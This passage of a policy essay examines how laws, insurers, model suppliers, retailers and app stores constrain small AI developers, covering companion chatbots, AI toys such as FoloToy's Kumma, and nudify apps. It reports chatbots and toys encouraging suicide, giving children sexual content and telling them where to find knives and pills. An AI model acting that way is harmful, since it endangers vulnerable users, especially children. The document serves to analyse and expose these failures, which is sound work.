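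Smaller companion apps often say that they are only for adults, so they don't need to make an announcement about teenagers, but teenagers can still get in. Regulators can influence such apps. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered one such app, Replika, from the American company Luka, to stop using Italians' data, partly because it didn't check ages. Luka removed sexual role-play at about the same time, but restored it the next month for people who had joined earlier. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

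Nomi, a chatbot from the small company Glimpse AI, is a worse case. In February 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that a Nomi character had encouraged a user to kill himself while he was deliberately testing how far it would go. The company replied that it didn't want to censor the chatbot. Garcia's lawsuit had been in the news for months by then, so publicity about another company's legal trouble wasn't enough to change Glimpse AI's approach.

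### Tests of companion apps and general chatbots

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with Stanford researchers in April 2025. Testers posing as teenagers easily obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and the non-profit rated all three an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a longer test of Character.AI. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to its characters for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296. The testers were looking for harmful interactions, so the rate doesn't describe an average child's experience. But the company's safeguards for teenagers should have covered these accounts.

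Large general chatbots also did badly in some tests. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, repeatedly gave ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. That figure isn't comparable with the rate of one harmful interaction every few minutes, which counted incidents in open conversation rather than answers to prepared questions.

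A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* offers a fairer comparison because it tested 25 consumer chatbots on the same simulated teenage health crises. The companion apps gave appropriate responses less often than the general assistants. This supports the idea that a leading lab's safety work gives its users some protection that smaller services lack. But a companion app also plays a character, and staying in character can conflict with telling a user to get help, so the product's purpose may explain as much of the gap as the developer's size.

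Short tests may also make general chatbots look safer than they are. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit mentions of self-harm fairly well in single exchanges but missed warning signs that emerged over longer conversations. Real use can last for months, and Sewell used Character.AI for ten. An app builder that relies on a leading lab's model would still need to test long conversations on its own product.

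### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law has no threshold for revenue, staff or computing power, so a two-person company has the same duties as a large one. It excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so Ashby is exempt because of what it sells, not its size.

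The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It can't let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish that procedure. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

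A small company can meet most of these requirements. A timer and a crisis message take little work, although recognising indirect signs of suicidal thoughts is harder. The law's main weakness is that its duties to minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so a company that never checks ages has fewer of them. The law is also much less strict than Character.AI's own limit, and a company could comply fully while its characters spent hours encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on them.

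People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees. Without the fees, few lawyers would take a $1,000 case. But a lawsuit still needs a victim who knows about the violation and a company that can pay.

The strongest evidence on compliance will come from the annual reports that operators must begin submitting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027. These must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were at risk or that the chatbot failed to detect those who were, so the state would also need to test the chatbots. Character.AI's 2026 measures on self-harm resemble what the law requires, but the company had begun referring users to a helpline more than a year before the law took effect.

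New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state attorney general can enforce it without a victim coming forward and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Chatbot laws in several more states are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

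The most prominent state actions so far have used older laws and concern the best-known companion app, Character.AI. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor. A small operator that nobody has complained about has less reason to expect regulators to act against it, even though the newer laws cover it.

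### How insurance could spread safety requirements

Insurers could press AI developers to take precautions, as they already do with large produce farms. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a companion app without a crisis procedure, or charge less if the company retested its model after every update. A small company that wanted insurance would then have to meet the insurer's standard even if no law required it.

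Some insurers have begun by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add them to an ordinary business liability policy, which then won't cover certain injuries or losses arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for other types of policy.

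Exclusions could lead a careful small developer to buy a specialised policy that requires safety tests, once it discovers that it has no cover. A careless developer is less likely to buy one unless a law or a customer requires insurance, and if it goes without, its victims will have even less to claim.

A few specialised policies do depend on tests. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before offering cover for losses caused by the system performing worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard, AIUC-1, that combines requirements for AI agents with audits and insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its agents after certification under this standard.

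These examples show that insurers can sell such policies, but not that small companies are buying them. ElevenLabs is a valuable company whose business customers want reassurance, whereas companion apps sell to individuals, who almost never ask about insurance. Most early policies also cover business losses, such as those caused by a customer-service agent's wrong answer, rather than a user's death. A companion chatbot can encourage dependence even when it works as its developer intended.

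### Objections to relying on insurers

The shortage of past claims makes AI risks especially hard to price. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companion apps for a year and receives no claims. The true chance of a claim could still be as high as about 1.5% per app per year (with 95% confidence). If an average claim cost $2 million, the expected cost per app could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000 a year. The insurer would have to guess, and a premium based on a cautious guess could be more than a small developer could pay. The settlements in the Character.AI cases are also confidential, so other insurers can't learn what those claims were worth.

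The Florida case also shows how hard it can be to trace harm to a chatbot, since even Sewell's therapist didn't suspect the app. If families rarely make the connection, insurers will rarely pay and will have little reason to demand precautions. Unlike contaminated food, however, a chatbot conversation usually leaves a record. An insurer could require companies to preserve these records after a serious incident, though keeping intimate conversations creates a privacy risk, as the Character.AI auction showed.

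Cost should be less of an obstacle to checking small chatbot companies than to checking small farms, because an insurer can test a chatbot from its own office. If each simulated conversation cost 10 cents, 1,000 would cost $100. The insurer could repeat the test every month and raise the premium if the results got worse. Long conversations would cost more, and someone would have to review doubtful answers, but the testing would still cost far less than inspecting a factory.

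None of this affects an anonymous developer who runs an app from abroad. A family may not find out whom to sue, and a developer who doesn't expect to pay damages has little reason to buy insurance. Lawmakers could require insurance for every companion app available in their state, but they would need a way to keep uninsured apps from reaching users there.

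## AI toys and "nudify" apps: suppliers, shops and app stores

Even an anonymous developer usually needs other companies to reach its customers. A toy maker may rent its chatbot from a model supplier and sell the toy through an online store, and a phone app needs to be listed in Apple's or Google's app store. These suppliers and stores can refuse to serve an unsafe developer without waiting for a lawsuit or a new law. They have recently had to decide what to do about talking toys and "nudify" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

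### A teddy bear called Kumma

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk to children. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it and three other AI toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Combs (2025) reports that Kumma explained in detail how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than 10 minutes. Kumma also told testers where to find knives, pills and plastic bags, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

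OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out. PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy first said it would stop selling its Kumma teddy bear, then withdrew all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range, Futurism reported. By December the bear was back on sale. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

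The improvement seems to have lasted. When PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). This is much better evidence than a promised audit, though FoloToy had good reason to expect PIRG to test Kumma again. It's also unclear how much of the improvement was due to OpenAI. Within days FoloToy had lost its supplier, stopped its sales and received a lot of bad publicity, and any of these could have led it to change.

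### Who controlled what

| Who | What they controlled | What they couldn't easily do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the model supplier | The model's safety tuning, the terms of use and FoloToy's access | See who was holding the bear |
| FoloToy, the toy maker | The choice of model, the bear's instructions and filters, and the advertised age | Change GPT-4o itself |
| The shop | Whether the bear was on sale | Repair a bear it had already sold |
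| The parent | Whether to buy the bear and when to switch it off | Test hours of conversation before buying |

FoloToy was in the best position to prevent the problem, because it knew that small children would use the bear and could have tested it as PIRG did. Once the problem was public, OpenAI had the most power to limit the harm. A toy like Kumma needs an internet connection to talk, so a supplier that cuts off the maker can stop every toy already sold from talking, unless the maker has another model ready, while a shop that removes a listing affects only future sales.

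### Suppliers' terms for children's products

OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13. But a toy maker reaches the model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* explains that the age limits apply to users, while developers often face no similar restriction.

OpenAI told Fox Business that it forbids any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18, and that it monitors and enforces this for every developer (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). A toy for young children can apparently comply if it is safe, and OpenAI has a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toy companies. Google's stricter terms bar developers from using its Gemini API in products for under-18s, but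 da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that some toys use it anyway.

To test how carefully suppliers check new developers, PIRG researchers signed up with five companies in March 2026, as Landymore describes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about what the researchers planned to build, and only Anthropic asked whether minors would use it. The researchers then built a teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. PIRG also found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models.

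A supplier could easily add a question about children to its sign-up form. A developer who lied would give the supplier a clear reason to close the account later, and an honest one would at least learn that there are rules about children. Suppliers could also look for toy makers among their existing customers. A toy maker's instructions to the model, such as to speak as a teddy bear for preschoolers, normally reach the supplier with each conversation, so an automated search could find many of them. Promises of confidentiality to business customers might limit such searches. Whatever monitoring OpenAI was doing in 2025, it announced no action against FoloToy until PIRG had published its transcripts.

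### Whether other toys improved

Researchers noted some improvement in the Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10 that PIRG had also tested in 2025. It was less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation. OpenAI had suspended only FoloToy, so publicity may be enough to get some firms to improve their toys.

Alilo sells a plastic bunny for children as young as three, which it advertised as using GPT-4o mini. When PIRG got sexually explicit answers from the bunny in December 2025, the company promised a rigorous review. A year later the bunny again gave explicit answers and told researchers where to find bleach and knives. The advertisement doesn't prove which model the bunny used, since a small company may name a famous model to boost sales, but OpenAI could have checked the claim against its own customer records.

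A $120 panda from GoLabs also failed in 2026 when it gave researchers a 10-point list of places to look for knives. Common Sense Media (2026) had tested a different selection of toys in January and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children, although every toy had some guardrails. The testers were looking for faults, so an ordinary child would probably hear fewer such answers.

PIRG found that the panda's and the bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations continued. Long conversations would be risky even if the filters stayed equally reliable throughout. If a filter let through one bad answer in 1,000, a child who heard 50 answers a day for a month would have about a 78% chance of hearing at least one. A toy maker that tries a few dozen questions before release could easily miss a fault that many families will encounter.

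OpenAI's action probably helped to change one firm, but the wider market changed little. R.J. Cross of PIRG had predicted this in 2025, when she called the removal of one product "far from a systemic fix".

### The shops' response

When NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw in November 2026, the plush cat, which its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" with children aged three and up, described massacres and gang rape. After reporters contacted the retailers, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the toy from their online stores, but Amazon kept selling it, according to *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026).

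On 23 November more than 150 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed the toys were safe. They had counted more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it required products to comply with the law.

Nine days later, Amazon had a new policy that requires brands to get its approval before selling AI toys, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*. Brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, get parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control the child's activity and data. Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo and Miko. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped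 organise the letter, said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that eBay hadn't taken similar action.

Amazon was under pressure from new state laws as well as the campaign. California had enacted a four-year ban on selling certain chatbot toys for under-16s, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's governor signed a five-year ban for children of 12 and under the day after the letter. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) gives both dates. Amazon would soon have had to remove many of these toys in two large states anyway. It has said it won't sell them in California once the ban starts, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Its approval scheme suggests it expects to sell some of them elsewhere.

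How well the scheme works will depend on what Amazon checks. As with supplements, a seller could get one product approved and sell another. A toy seller could do this just by changing the chatbot over the internet. AI companions for adults also remain on sale, so a seller might relabel a toy as an adult product and keep the same cartoon face on the box. Regular anonymous purchases would help against both practices.

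### "Nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores

A nudify app turns an ordinary photograph, often of a classmate or colleague, into a realistic nude image of that person. Apple's app store bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and Google's bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

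The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group, searched both stores in January 2026 and found 55 apps in Google's and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexual images of women, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that people had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times and that the apps had earned over $117 million. One of them, DreamFace, was rated for ages nine and up in Apple's store. The downloads don't show how many people made sexual images, because some of the apps also have harmless uses, such as animating a portrait.

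Within about a week of hearing from TTP and the broadcaster CNBC, Apple said it had removed 28 of the 47 apps (60%), according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Android Authority reported that many of the apps were gone from the two stores but several were still available.

In April, three months after the removals, TTP searched the stores again using terms such as "nudify" and "undress". Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the top results could produce altered images of women. Some of the apps appeared in paid advertisements, and the stores' autocomplete suggested searches that led to more of them. Users could still find such apps easily, but the 40% figure doesn't show how many were new and how many had returned after being removed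 in January.

Apple and Google can't easily blame their failure on a lack of information, because they review apps before listing them and anyone can search the stores for "undress". They also have a financial reason to act slowly, since they take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps. Their share of $117 million could be as much as $35 million, but that is tiny for either company, so carelessness may explain the failure better than greed.

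In May, 55 American civil society groups wrote to state attorneys general asking them to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The act deals mainly with images that someone has already made and shared, whereas removing an app can prevent people from making them.

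### Fast action, usually after outsiders complain

| Gatekeeper | Who exposed the problem | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PIRG | Suspended FoloToy within a day | Other toys sold as running on its models |
| Walmart, Target and Macy's | NBC News | Agreed to remove the Contixo cat when reporters called | Other AI toys |
| Amazon | PIRG, NBC News and the coalition | Began removing most AI toys for children nine days after the letter | A few toys, and companions for adults |
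| Apple | TTP and CNBC | Removed 28 apps in about a week | Similar apps in April's search results |

Courts and regulators rarely move this quickly, as the Peanut Corporation of America case showed. But in all four cases the gatekeeper was responding to a journalist or campaign group, and Amazon's new policy came more than a year after PIRG's first tests of AI toys. A small developer therefore has little to fear until an outsider happens to test its product. Large meat buyers test deliveries themselves instead of waiting for a newspaper to report a problem.

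Gatekeepers also have more influence over a toy maker than over the maker of a nudify app. FoloToy could make its Kumma teddy bear safer and still sell it. An app that people download to make fake nude images of their classmates would lose its customers if it stopped making them, so its developer has a strong incentive to return under another name if it is removed.

Makers of AI toys and "nudify" apps can also avoid a supplier's restrictions by switching suppliers. A talking toy's model runs on a remote server, so the maker can replace it without changing the toy. If the maker switched to an open-weight model, no supplier could suspend its account, and the licence terms for such models are hard to enforce. Character.AI's move to open-weight models shows that a consumer chatbot can keep running after such a change.

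There is little direct evidence that developers switch to another supplier's model after a suspension. Kumma's return to the shops doesn't show that FoloToy switched, because OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension and may have restored FoloToy's access. Outsiders would struggle to detect a switch, since a toy's voice and character can stay the same when the model changes. An app developer removed from Apple's app store has fewer alternatives on the iPhone, though it can still run a website.

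### Objections to private gatekeeping

Some campaigners who want AI toys off the shelves also dislike leaving the decision to Amazon. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) quotes the argument that parents can't rely on corporations to decide which toys are safe. Amazon is unelected and can relax its policy after Christmas as quickly as it adopted it. Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained that it was unclear how Amazon would approve brands, and asked the company to make the process transparent and involve child development experts.

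J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British group that joined the campaign, praised Amazon for acting "where most governments have not". He has a point, since the American bans cover only two states and hadn't yet taken effect. He also wants governments to catch up, which is consistent with his praise for Amazon. A shop can stop selling a dangerous toy within a week, while a law may take a year to write but would bind every shop, including eBay.

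Enforcement is uneven too. In early 2026 people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women on a large scale, which is much the same harm that nudify apps cause. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store but didn't, though it did remove 28 lesser-known apps. Grok's many legitimate uses may justify the difference, because removing it would affect far more innocent users, but it also has far more users who could misuse it. A small developer would reasonably conclude that the rules apply only to companies without xAI's legal resources.

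Gatekeepers can also harm lawful and even relatively careful products. Amazon removed Miko's toys along with Alilo's, although Miko says PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails. PIRG is concerned about privacy and children's emotional development as well as bad answers, so a toy with good guardrails may still be a bad idea. But a company that spends money on safety has less reason to continue if it gets the same treatment as one that doesn't. Amazon could fix this by approving the better brands quickly and telling the others which tests they failed.

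In an earlier case involving political speech, AI News (2024) reported that OpenAI suspended the start-up Delphi in January 2024 for building Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips to promote him. The bot carried a disclaimer telling visitors what it was, but OpenAI's policies still forbade it. A supplier has good reasons not to want its model impersonating candidates. But if the few companies with the best models all adopted the same rule, they would in effect decide which campaign tools are available, without a vote or a right of appeal.

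A developer rejected by one supplier can usually go to another or use an open-weight model. This protects lawful products from one company's bad judgment, but it also lets another company like Alilo get around a rejection. A rule that every supplier had to follow would close this gap, but if the rule were mistaken, developers would find it much harder to escape. The case for such a rule is therefore strongest for products that hardly anyone would defend, such as apps made to undress people without their consent, and weaker for political chatbots or a toy that a careful company has tested.
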